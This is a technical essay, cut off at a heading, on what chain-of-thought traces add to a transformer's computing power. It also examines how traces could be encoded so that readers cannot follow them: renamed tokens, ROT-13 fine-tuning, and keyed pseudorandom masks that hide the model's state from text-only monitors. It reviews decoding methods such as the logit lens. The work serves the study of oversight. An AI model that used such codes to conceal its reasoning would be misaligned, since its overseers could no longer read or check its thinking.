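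Suppose a TC0 circuit can compute the whole trace from the question, as it can when the trace is a row of dots. A somewhat deeper TC0 circuit can then compute the answer by producing the trace and simulating the model's forward pass on it, so the problem is in TC0. To take a model beyond TC0, a trace has to contain something that no TC0 circuit can compute from the question alone.

A trace also adds nothing beyond TC0 if there are too few possible traces. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a trace of about log *n* tokens is too short to help. The circuit has one branch for each possible trace. Each branch checks that every token in its trace is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Since the whole trace is already given, the branch can check all positions at once. Exactly one branch passes every check, and the circuit outputs that branch's answer.

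With a vocabulary of 0 and 1, there are 2^*T* possible traces of *T* tokens. If *T* is at most a constant times log *n*, this number is polynomial in *n* and the circuit stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give the same bound for a single transformer that handles all input lengths, improving on their earlier bound of L.

The argument depends on how many bits the trace can carry rather than how many tokens it has. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives the circuit's size as a polynomial multiplied by |Σ|^*T*, where |Σ| is the vocabulary size and *T* is the number of tokens. If the vocabulary grows polynomially with the question's length *n*, each token can carry about log *n* bits, so the argument covers only a constant number of tokens.

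The argument also extends to long traces in which little depends on the computation. Suppose a trace runs to many pages, but a TC0 circuit could write all of it given the question and a string *b* of at most *c* log *n* bits. For a question of a million tokens, log *n* is about 20. There are only about *n*^*c* such strings, so a larger circuit can try each one, write out the corresponding trace and check it as before. A model therefore cannot solve problems outside TC0 by writing a long essay in which only a few word choices depend on its calculations. This extension is an inference, but it uses only the published argument.

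This argument does not apply to the partial products of 1,000 rearrangements, which can form 120^1000 possible sequences, a number with more than 2,000 digits. But having many possible traces is not enough either.

### Copying the question

Suppose that a model working on the S5 word problem simply copies the list of rearrangements from the question into its trace. The first three steps would compare as follows with a trace of partial products:

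| Step | Trace that copies the question | Trace of partial products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two objects | B A C D E |
| 2 | Move the first object to the end | A C D E B |
| 3 | Swap the first two objects | C A D E B |

The trace of partial products and the trace of rearrangements each have one token per step and 120^1000 possible versions. They also contain the same information, since you can find each rearrangement by comparing neighbouring partial products, and every partial product by applying the rearrangements in turn.

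The copied trace nevertheless does not take the model beyond TC0, because a TC0 circuit can make the copy itself. If TC0 differs from NC1, no constant-depth transformer can solve the problem at every length with such a trace. Comparing two neighbouring orders takes one table lookup, but composing 1,000 rearrangements is the problem the model started with. A trace therefore has to hold the state in a form that lets the next forward pass recover it, not just one that would allow recovery given enough time.

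A trace contains results that took many consecutive steps to compute, so the model's next pass doesn't have to repeat those steps. Measuring the information in the trace would miss this benefit. If a model always picks its most likely next token, as the theorems assume, the question already determines every token of the trace, so the trace adds no information beyond the question.

An encoding can destroy this benefit by accident. If a model is given a list of rearrangements and knows the current order at each step, but writes down only how it differs from the previous order, the encoded trace just copies the rearrangements in the question. More generally, a code is risky if decoding each token requires first decoding the one before it, because the next pass may then have to work through a chain as long as the trace.

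Whether recording only differences is harmful depends on the task. Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine construction also records only changes, and it works because TC0 circuits can add up all the head's moves at once. Rearrangements are harder because their order matters, so a model cannot just count how often each one occurs.

The counterexample, like the limits on immediate answers, concerns questions of unlimited length, so a deep model may still handle a copied list at practical lengths. In their paper on depth, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers can recognize any regular language on inputs of length *n*, so 45 layers are enough for 1,000 rearrangements. Adding width helps much less, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0, even if its width is polynomial in *n*.

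They also tested this by training transformers without a trace on a version of the task that uses only the 60 rearrangements made up of an even number of swaps, which is just as hard in theory. Each model was trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, and the researchers recorded the longest length at which it gave the right running product at least 95% of the time. According to curves fitted to the best runs, going from 6 to 24 layers raised this length from about 23 to about 310. Making a six-layer model eight times as wide raised it only from about 9 to about 30. A trained model can thus undo some scrambling within one pass, and how much depends mainly on its depth.

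### What a trace can leave out

A trace needs to preserve only the parts of a computation that later steps use. In the S5 problem, each step needs only the latest partial product and the next rearrangement, so an encoding could make the first 998 tokens unrecoverable without affecting step 1,000. In a circuit, a gate's output is needed only until the model has computed the last gate that uses it. In the Turing machine construction, the model no longer needs a symbol once a later one has overwritten it, but it still needs the earlier head movements to work out where the head is.

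The trace can even omit part of the current state if the next pass can compute that part from the question. In the S5 problem, one such part is whether the current order of the five objects is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach. The 120 possible orders form 60 pairs that differ only by a swap of the first two objects, so each pair contains one even and one odd order.

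A model can write down only the pair, without recording which of the two orders is current. In the next pass, it counts how many of the rearrangements so far were odd. If the count is even, the current order is the even member of the pair. TC0 circuits can do this counting, so 60 different tokens are enough and the trace never has to specify the exact order. At constant precision, the method fails on long questions for the same reason that the code with growing blocks does.

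The trace can also skip steps. By the enumeration argument, a TC0 circuit can compose about log *n* rearrangements at once, since it only has to check roughly *n*⁷ possible sequences of partial products. For a million rearrangements, the model could then write one token for every 20, or 50,000 in total. The circuit in this argument would be impractically large, but a real model could merge 20 rearrangements in pairs in only five rounds. Either way, the trace would omit most intermediate results, even if the model used no code.

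How much a trace can omit also depends on how much of the text each pass can take in. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies an idealized model in which only a constant amount of information can pass from earlier parts of the text to later ones. This model needs a number of tokens proportional to *n* to find the majority among *n* bits, which a log-precision transformer can do with no trace at all. To decide whether a route connects two points in a network, it needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of links. The proof constructs pairs of inputs with different answers that the model cannot tell apart unless its trace is long enough. An encoding for such a model would have to preserve much more of the computation in the trace.

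### Readers who have the weights

A reader with the model's weights can decode whatever the next forward pass can, by running that pass on the question and the trace so far. A key stored in the weights doesn't protect the trace from this reader, who has the key too. These conclusions are inferences from the theorems, which are about what models can compute, not what readers can learn. They don't apply to a reader who sees only the text, who may be unable to break codes based on pseudorandom functions.

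The state is easy to find in transformers that theorists build by hand. Just before the gate-by-gate transformer of Li and colleagues writes a new token, the second and third entries of its final vector contain the two values it has just retrieved, and the fourth contains the output of the new gate. Their wider transformer has a reserved set of entries for the intermediate results of its circuit, which would include the decoded state if part of the circuit does the decoding. In a trained model, nobody has assigned the entries, so a reader would have to search for the state.

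However, the plain state may not appear anywhere. In the model that writes one of 120 unrelated words for each order, the feed-forward network can map the current word and the next rearrangement directly to the next word, without representing an order such as "B A C D E". The reader would find only code words in the vectors, as in the text.

The reader can still find out by experiment what a code word means. Suppose the model has written 999 of its 1,000 words. The reader keeps these words fixed, replaces the last rearrangement in the question with each of the 120 possible ones in turn, and lets the model finish. Only one replacement leads to the answer that the objects are back in their original order. That replacement undoes the current order, so it reveals which order the 999th word stands for. The reader only needs to run the model on edited text, without examining the vectors.

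This works because there are few possible states and the reader knows the task. With a state of 1,000 bits, a reader cannot try every possibility and may not know which experiments would be informative, but more limited experiments remain possible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which describes language models as Turing machines with several tapes, points out that later passes depend on the tokens, not on the characters displayed to a person. It proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of trace: its own, a correct one supplied by the experimenter, one with a minimal error, and an irrelevant one of the same length.

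Two of these comparisons can be run without knowing the code. If changing a single token changes the answer, the model is using that token. If irrelevant text of the same length works as well as the trace, the content of the trace probably does not matter. Supplying a correct encoded trace is harder, because the experimenter has to know how to write in the code. None of these comparisons shows what a token means.

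If a model keeps part of its state in a file or gets it from another model, the reader needs access to that state as well as the weights. Even a reader with access to everything may not understand the trace. In the gate-by-gate construction, the values are unencoded 0s and 1s, and someone with the weights can also read the circuit's wiring from the position encodings. If the circuit has a million gates, that person could predict every later token and test the effect of any change, and still not know what the calculation is about.

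## Renamed tokens: a code that costs nothing in theory but has to be learned

The simplest way to encode a trace is to rename its tokens. A fixed list gives each token a unique replacement, and the model writes the replacement wherever a legible model would write the original. The 120 unrelated words that stand for the 120 orders of five objects are a code of this kind. The theorem about TC0 functions implies that such a code keeps its expressive power, because decoding a token takes a single table lookup. A more direct proof shows that renaming also needs no extra layers, width, precision or tokens.

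### Moving the rows of two matrices

Only two parts of a transformer depend on which token is which. The embedding matrix *E* has one row per token, which the network takes as its input vector for that token. The output matrix *W* also has one row per token. After the last layer, the model multiplies each row of *W* by the final vector *h* to score each token as the next one. The layers in between work on vectors in the same way, whatever tokens they came from.

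Let π be the renaming, so that π(*v*) replaces *v*. To build the renamed model, move the row of each token *v* to π(*v*) in both matrices and leave all other weights alone:

$$E'_{\pi(v)} = E_v, \qquad W'_{\pi(v)} = W_v$$

Now give this model a renamed text. At each position it looks up the row for π(*v*) and finds the numbers that used to belong to *v*. The vectors for positions have not changed, since they depend only on a token's place in the text. The first layer therefore receives exactly what it would receive in the original model reading the original text, and so does every later layer. The final vector *h* is the same too, and the score of π(*v*) is $W'_{\pi(v)} \cdot h = W_v \cdot h$, which is the original score of *v*. For any preceding text *c*, this gives

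$$p'(\pi(v) \mid \pi(c)) = p(v \mid c)$$

where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the original and the renamed model assign to the next token. Where the original model writes *v*, the renamed one writes π(*v*). Each model appends its token and runs again, so the same argument applies to the next token and to the whole trace.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) gives a short version of this proof in an argument about models trained on reversed text. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) prove the result for a complete text-generating transformer in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*. They train networks that take other networks' weights as input, so they need to know which changes to the weights leave a model's behaviour the same. Two such changes are renaming the vocabulary and reordering the attention heads within a layer.

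Renaming preserves expressive power, and because all the probabilities match, the renamed model also gets exactly the same questions right and wrong as the original.

### Three steps with code words

In the S5 example, the first three steps might look like this:

| Step | Rearrangement in the question | Legible token | Renamed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two objects | B A C D E | river |
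| 2 | Move the first object to the end | A C D E B | copper |
| 3 | Swap the first two objects | C A D E B | Tuesday |

When the model starts on step 2, the last token in its trace is "river". The embedding row for "river" contains the numbers that the legible model stores for B A C D E. Attention fetches the second rearrangement from the question, and the feed-forward network looks up the pair in the same table of 14,400 entries. The result best matches the output row that belongs to A C D E B in the legible model. Here that row belongs to "copper", so the model writes "copper". Step 3 works the same way.

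In this example, the renaming swaps the 120 order tokens with 120 words that the task does not otherwise use. It leaves all other tokens unchanged, so the question and the answer stay readable.

Ordinary language is less convenient, because the same words occur in the question, the trace and the answer. One solution is to give every word a twin for use in the trace, with the same embedding row. The network then processes a word and its twin identically as input, but it must output twins inside the trace and originals outside it. An attention head can use the markers that open and close the trace to detect which case applies, and record the result in one extra entry of the vector. The output matrix can use this entry to raise the scores of all the twins or all the originals. This extension is an inference from the published proof, and what it adds to the network does not grow with the length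 of the text.

### Why ROT-13 is a different kind of code

ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "capital" becomes "pncvgny". Although the cipher is one-to-one on letters, it does not rename tokens, so reordering matrix rows cannot produce it. A language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives common strings a token of their own. A frequent English word is therefore often a single token, but its ROT-13 version is a rare string that the tokenizer has to cut into several.

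The model therefore has to combine several pieces to read a word, and to write one it has to spell out a word it has already chosen while keeping track of its place. In theory, a letter cipher leaves expressive power intact. Tokens have a maximum length, so the trace grows by at most a constant factor, and decoding a token's worth of text involves only a limited number of neighbouring pieces. But every extra token takes another forward pass and uses up some of a real model's limited context window.

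### A solution that training can miss

A model trained from scratch on consistently renamed text should learn it just as well, on average, as a model trained on the original. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves the underlying symmetry. If the initial weights are independent draws from the same distribution, reordering a network's inputs reorders the whole course of gradient descent in the same way. Renaming tokens reorders the rows of the embedding and output matrices, so the same argument applies.

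A pretrained model is different because training has already tied each row to the ordinary use of a word. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's knowledge of one set of names helps it with another. They trained small models on English books, and in some runs part of the text used a duplicate vocabulary, with a different token for every original one. Giving each duplicate the same rows as its original would be a perfect solution.

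The table shows their results in perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has narrowed the next token down to.

| Training text | Perplexity on original English | Perplexity on renamed English |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion tokens, all original | 21.9 | – |
| 0.6 billion tokens, all original | 25.3 | – |
| 0.12 billion tokens, all original | 48.4 | – |
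| 1.2 billion tokens, half original and half renamed | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 1.2 billion tokens, 90% original and 10% renamed | 22.5 | 32.8 |
| 1.2 billion tokens, original in the first half of training and renamed in the second | Over a billion | 31.4 |

With an even split, the model did slightly worse than one trained on half as much text in a single vocabulary, so training on one copy did not improve results on the other. When 90% of the text was original, some knowledge carried over. The model reached 32.8 on the renamed copy, better than the 48.4 reached by a model trained on the same amount of renamed text alone.

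The last row comes closest to renaming a pretrained model's tokens. A model first trained on 0.6 billion tokens of original English did worse on the renamed copy than one trained from scratch, and it could no longer predict the original. But the models had only 85 million parameters, and Schäfer and colleagues found that more knowledge carried over in larger models and longer runs when one vocabulary dominated. Their results show that gradient descent can miss a solution that is easy to write down, but they don't show that a large model would miss it as badly.

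### Using a code from instructions alone

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so the model has to learn the code from the text in its context. *Lexinvariant Language Models* by Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) gives an upper bound on how much text this takes for a predictor that knows the language but not which token stands for which word. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the predictor's average error falls below ε by the time it has seen about *d*/ε⁴ tokens, where *d* is the vocabulary size. For an error of 0.1, that is 260,000 tokens for a 26-letter alphabet and 320 million for a 32,000-token vocabulary.

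Real text can take much less. The researchers trained a model with 150 million parameters that gave each character a new random vector in every passage, so it could not learn a fixed meaning for any character. After 511 characters of a passage, its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed far more slowly, because most of the vocabulary occurs once or not at all in a short passage.

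Ordinary pretrained models pick up a renaming only weakly. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some words in short prompts, so that "school" might become "apple" throughout. As a control, they used random replacements that changed each time and so could not be decoded. With 60% of the vocabulary renamed and 20 worked examples in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether product reviews were positive in 72.3% of cases, compared with 64.7% in the control. Across four models and four tasks, most gains were under eight percentage points, and a 70-billion-parameter model gained no more from the consistent code than the 8-billion-parameter one.

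That experiment only required models to read the code, but a model with an encoded trace also has to write it. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Rashid*, tested both by disguising ten languages, including French and Hindi, with letter substitutions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 word lists, sample translations and notes on grammar. These materials improved its translations into English but hardly helped it translate into the disguised languages. By the strictest measure, 11.9% of translations into English scored above the worst possible grade, compared with only 1% of translations into the disguised languages. The tested models also failed to undo the cipher when given step-by-step instructions.

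Bafna and colleagues also cite a study of reasoning rather than translation. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models struggle to reason in ciphers when instructed to.

Prompting also failed for Fang and Marks (2025) in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They asked four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to reason in ROT-13 about questions as simple as the capital of Hawaii. None produced legible ROT-13, even when the prompt listed letters with their replacements. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did, so even in 2024 not all language models had this difficulty. All the models in these experiments are at least a year old, so the failures are poor evidence about current ones.

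### Fine-tuning a model to reason in ROT-13

Failure under prompting is also weak evidence about what a model can learn. Fang and Marks then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. They collected its responses to user questions, used a program to convert the reasoning into ROT-13, and left the final answers in English. Because the converted text took more tokens, they cut off each response at 2,048 tokens. Training on 85,500 of these examples took about 25 hours on five processors.

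Each of the 50 test questions required two lookups. One asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then her home state, California. The fine-tuned model named the right person in 73.5% of its traces and the right state in 83.7%, counting near matches because it often made spelling mistakes. Its final answer was right 72% of the time.

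These figures do not measure how much the cipher reduced accuracy, because a model can also get such questions wrong in English. A language model wrote most of the questions, and the answer key contains errors. It lists New York as the birthplace of Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England, and Georgia as that of Ralph Bunche, who was born in Detroit, so a model that made no mistakes would score below 100%. The test does show that a model that could not use the cipher when prompted can learn to do most two-step lookups in it.

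The renaming proof changes only the embedding and output matrices. Fang and Marks kept those two matrices fixed and trained small adjustments to the attention and feed-forward layers. Their model therefore could not learn the code by relabelling its vocabulary, and had to learn to translate inside the network.

Training models to reason in a different language gives a similar result on a larger scale. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tunes open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Before training, none of 1,000 traces was in Greek, even when the question was. Afterwards, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, and their general ability stayed within a few points of its earlier level. The original models could already answer questions in Greek, so training only had to change their habit of reasoning in other languages.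 An unfamiliar code may take more examples, because models would also have to learn the code itself.

### Recovering the text from activations

Fang and Marks wanted to know whether someone who does not know the cipher could recover the reasoning from the model's activations, the vectors inside its layers. They used the logit lens, which multiplies the vector at an intermediate layer by the output matrix to show which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

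While the model spelled out a word in ROT-13, the logit lens often showed the English word. The lens worked best around layer 58 of 80, and much less well at layer 40. The model apparently computed the English word first and encoded it in the last layers. For a question about the president in 1905, the decoded text included the fragments "figure out who president was" and "Roosevelt was born New York City".

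Fang and Marks turned such fragments into readable prose by dropping repeated words and having a small language model rewrite the rest. A larger model then graded the result's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Averaging over several layers hardly improved the grades, but keeping only the tokens that the logit lens showed with high confidence raised them considerably.

In a more targeted test, they also recorded the model's activations for a name such as "Sally Ride" and subtracted those for random words. The activations during encoded reasoning most closely resembled the resulting pattern where the trace mentioned the name. The match was best around layer 20, well before the layers where the English words became visible.

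The logit lens worked because the output matrix still linked each row to its English word. In the renamed model from the proof, the same method would show only code words at every layer, because the rows have new names. A reader who also had the original model could match rows between the two and recover the full list of renamed words, but without it would need another way to decode them.

One could train a decoder. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues faced this problem with their 150-million-parameter model, whose output matrix changed with every passage, so they trained a small network to predict the true character from the model's final activations. Given text in a letter cipher, this decoder recovered the key with an average precision of 99.6% by the end of a 512-character passage. Training it required text whose true characters were known, but the cipher could be new. The larger model had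 never learned a particular cipher either, so a program given only the text can break a simple letter substitution from a few hundred characters of English.

Fang and Marks caution that their case may be unusually easy. They trained the model lightly, on translations of its own English reasoning, which probably encouraged it to keep reasoning in English internally. A code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word by word, and the logit lens might show nothing useful.

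### What written steps make learnable

Unlike a prompted model, the fine-tuned model had thousands of examples with every step written in the code. Step-by-step examples can make a task learnable even when a trace adds no expressive power. For example, a single forward pass can decide whether a hidden selection of bits in a string contains an odd number of 1s, because the problem is in TC0, but the task is hard to learn from the answers alone. Changing any one of the selected bits reverses the answer, so a model that has found all but one of them still predicts no better than chance, and gradient descent gets almost no indication of whether it is getting closer. If the examples also give the running result after each selected bit, every step depends on just two bits and is easy to learn.

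For tasks outside TC0, the written steps provide both the training signal and the expressive power. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers from scratch to combine 8 to 128 rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 even ones. Models that learned to write the running product after each rearrangement solved the task at every length. Erasing the trace reduced their accuracy to chance, one in 60. Models trained without a trace failed once the list became too long for their depth.

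He and colleagues also trained models to write a limited number of steps, and only the models that wrote one step per rearrangement solved the task. In theory, a trace can skip steps because one pass can combine several rearrangements, so training found a narrower range of solutions than the theorems allow. Each of the 60 rearrangements was a single token that had no meaning for the network before training, so different names would have made no difference.

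Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, went further and proved that gradient descent finds such solutions. In their set-up, the question is a list of clauses such as $x_1 = g_1(x_0)$, each of which contains an action that turns one variable's value into the next. The trace gives the values one by one. The proof makes strong assumptions:

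- **Architecture.** The transformer has one layer with softmax attention and no position encodings. Each clause enters as a unit of five tokens, whose embeddings are fixed vectors at right angles to each other.
- **Restricted training.** The feed-forward network first learns single steps, and attention then learns to find the right clause in longer problems. Only two of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix can change, and the model's output scores have an upper limit.
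- **Supervision.** At each step of the initial training, the model sees the correct values for all earlier steps.
- **Data.** The actions are random and no variable occurs twice in a chain. The guarantees hold as the vocabulary size *d* grows without limit, while the number of different actions grows much more slowly.

The length of chain that the learned method can solve depends on the actions. In one case, exactly one action turns any given value into any other, as when each action moves a clock hand by a fixed number of hours. After training on chains of one and two steps, the model in this case solves chains of up to about $d^{c}$ steps almost perfectly, for some constant *c* between 0 and 1.

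The second case covers all rearrangements of a set of objects, with the trace following the position of one object. This task is complete for NC1 when there are at least five objects. A trained model can handle chains only twice as long as those it has learned, because attention is less precise. With five objects, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a given object to a given place, so the model can look at the wrong clause and still get the right value one time in five. This weakens the training signal for finding the right clause. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that the model can overcome the length limit by training on its own traces. Each round doubles the length it can solve, until the chains use all the available variables. They describe this as the first proof that gradient descent can teach a constant-depth transformer a task outside TC0, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1.

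Renaming the values doesn't affect this proof, because the embeddings are interchangeable and the initial weights are random. The same guarantees hold if every example uses the code consistently. However, changing what the trace records can make a difference. If it recorded the whole order of the objects instead of one object's position, only one rearrangement would lead from each order to the next, so looking at the wrong clause would rarely give the right result.

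The theorem applies to a small network that starts from random weights, so it does not predict how many examples a pretrained model needs to learn a code. A fixed renaming is a table with one entry per token, which limits how much the model has to learn. In the S5 problem, a single trace of 1,000 steps contains each of the 120 code words about eight times. Codes based on pseudorandom functions have no table that an efficient learner could fill in from examples.

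## Keyed codes that only the model can undo

A fixed renaming gives every code word one permanent meaning, so a program with enough text can work out those meanings. A keyed code can use a secret number, the key, stored in the model's weights, to change what its tokens mean at every step. A trace written in such a code can in theory keep its full expressive power while an efficient program that reads only the text can extract nothing from it. This follows from the condition on TC0 codes if TC0 contains pseudorandom functions, a standard tool of cryptography. Their existence in TC0 depends on unproved but widely held assumptions.

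### Functions that pass for random

A pseudorandom function takes a key and an input and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. It is defined by a test in which an observer submits inputs to a sealed box and sees the outputs. The box contains either the function with a randomly chosen key or a truly random function, which picks a random output for each new input and repeats it whenever that input comes back. The function is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time observer can tell which function the box contains noticeably better than by guessing. A weak pseudorandom function only has to pass this test when the inputs are chosen at random rather than by the observer.

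The limit on running time rules out trying every key, since even a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

A transformer can use such a function within one forward pass only if the function is in TC0. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0, as Qian recounts in *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026). The security of these functions depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of solving the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, a related problem about powers in modular arithmetic.

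*McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang, 2016) proves that a single layer of threshold gates is too shallow to produce even a weak pseudorandom function. A threshold gate adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the total is large enough, so a flat boundary separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. An efficient algorithm can check whether a set of examples allows such a boundary, and randomly labelled examples almost never do once there are slightly more than 2*n* of them for inputs of *n* bits. With 100-bit inputs, a little over 200 examples would be enough to tell the function from a random one.

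Transformers with constant precision are also at a disadvantage, since their forward passes can compute only AC0 functions. Qian cites an algorithm by Linial, Mansour and Nisan that learns these functions from random examples in quasipolynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than polynomial time. An observer with quasipolynomial time could therefore recognize any AC0 function.

### Masking the state

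In the S5 problem, seven bits record the current order. A pseudorandom function of the question and the step number could supply seven more, called a mask. The model would flip the recorded bits wherever the mask has a 1 and write the result as a token. In the next pass, it would compute the same mask again and flip the same bits back.

The text reveals nothing about the state to an efficient reader. If the masks came from a truly random function, each would be seven new random bits, and the written token would be equally likely to be any of the 128 possible patterns, whatever the state. An efficient reader who learned something about the state from the real trace could therefore tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, which contradicts its definition.

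The function that generates the masks has to depend on the question as well as the step. If the same masks were reused for every question, a reader could compare two traces and see exactly which bits of their states differ.

Computing a mask and flipping bits are both TC0 operations, so by the theorem about TC0 tokens, some log-precision transformer can write the masked trace and reach the same answers as with a readable one. This is an inference from two published results. The trace stays the same length because each state still takes one token, but the model needs more layers and more width. Since the masks do not depend on the state, the model can compute the old and new masks in parallel, which adds only the depth needed to compute one mask.

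In asymptotic theory, the key has to get longer as the question does, because a reader with polynomial time could try every key of a fixed length. The result therefore belongs to the non-uniform setting of Li and colleagues. A real model has a single key, and its security depends on how many keys a reader can try in practice.

The masks also cannot hide what a reader could work out without the trace. Anyone who recognizes the S5 problem can apply the 1,000 rearrangements and obtain every partial product that the model encoded, so the code protects the state only if the reader does not know which computation the model is performing. A reader could still tell that there is a code, because the trace would look like a string of random tokens.

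### From factoring to lattices

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers and solve the problems behind Diffie–Hellman in polynomial time, so Naor and Reingold's functions would not be secure against a reader with such a machine.

Their assumptions may also be false for another reason. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that on December 3, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery that threatens cryptographic algorithms now in use. The agency did not name the algorithms. According to Gongora, in *Digital security*, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has advised people to assume that the discovery affects RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, and elliptic curve systems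 rely on the difficulty of problems of the Diffie–Hellman type. The details are still secret, so it is unknown whether the discovery would break a TC0 pseudorandom function.

Qian's November 2026 paper bases a weak pseudorandom function in TC0 on a different assumption, one about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all the whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Finding short vectors in a lattice seems hard when the dimension is high, even for quantum computers.

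The key of Qian's function is a list of *N* numbers modulo a prime *q*. An input is a table of random numbers with *d* rows of length *N*. For each row, the function multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the key and adds up the products modulo *q*. If the function output these sums, an observer could find the key with ordinary linear algebra after seeing about *N* of them.

A well-known remedy, learning with errors, adds a small random error to every sum. Random errors would not suit a trace, because the model has to get the same mask when it reads a token as when it wrote it. Qian's function instead discards information by rounding. For nearly all rows, the rounding only records whether a sum is smaller than the one before it. The output is essentially the number of such drops, modulo *q*. TC0 circuits can do the multiplying, comparing and counting.

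Qian proves that any efficient quantum algorithm that can tell the function's outputs from random numbers could be turned into efficient quantum algorithms for two lattice problems:

- **GapSVP.** Decide whether a lattice has a nonzero vector shorter than a given length, or whether all its nonzero vectors are longer than γ times that length.
- **SIVP.** Find *N* independent lattice vectors, none longer than γ times the shortest length at which *N* independent vectors exist.

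The factor γ is about *q*, ignoring logarithmic factors. These algorithms would work for every lattice of dimension *N*, including the hardest. The function is therefore secure if each problem is hard for at least some lattices, which is a weaker assumption than that it is hard for typical ones.

Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen introduced rounding in place of random errors in 2012, and some of the functions they built are also in TC0. But when the modulus *q* was only polynomially large, the standard security proof for rounding required a limit, fixed in advance, on how many outputs an observer would see. Qian's function uses a polynomial *q* without needing that limit. Qian also describes work by Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026), who built full pseudorandom functions from learning with errors. Those functions are in NC1, so they may be too deep for a single forward pass.

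Qian's result has two drawbacks for encoded traces. The function is secure only for random inputs, and a step number is not random. A model that samples its tokens could produce random inputs, but the theorems about traces assume it always picks the most likely token. The function is also far too large to use. Its dimension *d* grows like λ¹⁶⁰, where λ is a security parameter, and even at λ = 1 the formula gives more than 10⁸¹ rows. Qian chose generous exponents to simplify the proof and expects a finer analysis could reduce them.

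The quantum attack that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 does not affect Qian's assumption, because it exploits the special algebraic structure of module lattices and Qian's lattices need not have any. Cryptographic systems use this structure to be more efficient, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured lattices. Another new quantum algorithm solves a problem closely related to learning with errors, but it does not break learning with errors itself because it needs more quantum states than the known reductions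 can supply (*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem*, 2026).

### Counting layers in a real hash function

TC0 allows any constant depth, so a function's membership in TC0 does not show whether it would fit into an actual model. In *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026) counted the layers for several hash functions. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string from which, in practice, nobody can recover the input. Cryptographers also use keyed hash functions as pseudorandom functions, but they trust them because attacks have failed rather than because of a proof about lattices or factoring.

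One of the functions is Keccak, the basis of the SHA-3 standard. It keeps an internal state of 25 words and scrambles it in rounds. The full version has 64-bit words, 1,600 bits in all, and 24 rounds. Domunco and colleagues used a program that translates code into layers of threshold gates, and found that a round takes six layers:

| Operation | Effect | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Replaces each bit with 1 if an odd number of 11 particular bits are 1, and with 0 otherwise | 2 |
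| ρ and π | Move bits to new places | 0 |
| χ | Combines each bit with two others | 3 |
| ι | Flips some bits, chosen in advance for each round | 1 |

Moving bits costs nothing because the wires between layers can do it. An input layer and an output layer bring the total for one block of input to

$$6 \times 24 + 2 = 146$$

A compiled version with 24 rounds and 16-bit words had 146 layers. The widest layer is in θ, which uses 11 gates per bit of state. The full version has 1,600 bits of state, so its widest layer would have 11 × 1,600 = 17,600 gates. The researchers compiled only smaller versions and took this width from a formula that matched them.

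They also describe two ways to put these circuits into a transformer, both using about one transformer layer per circuit layer. The first keeps everything in a single vector and does all the computation in the feed-forward networks, so the vector needs at least 17,600 entries. The second gives every gate its own token and uses attention to pass values between gates. Its feed-forward networks can be narrow, but it assumes a form of attention that softmax cannot reproduce exactly.

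The 70-billion-parameter model that Fang and Marks taught to reason in ROT-13 has 80 layers, so a 146-layer circuit would not fit into it. The strongest closed models cannot be compared this way because their developers do not publish layer counts.

### Does the count set a minimum?

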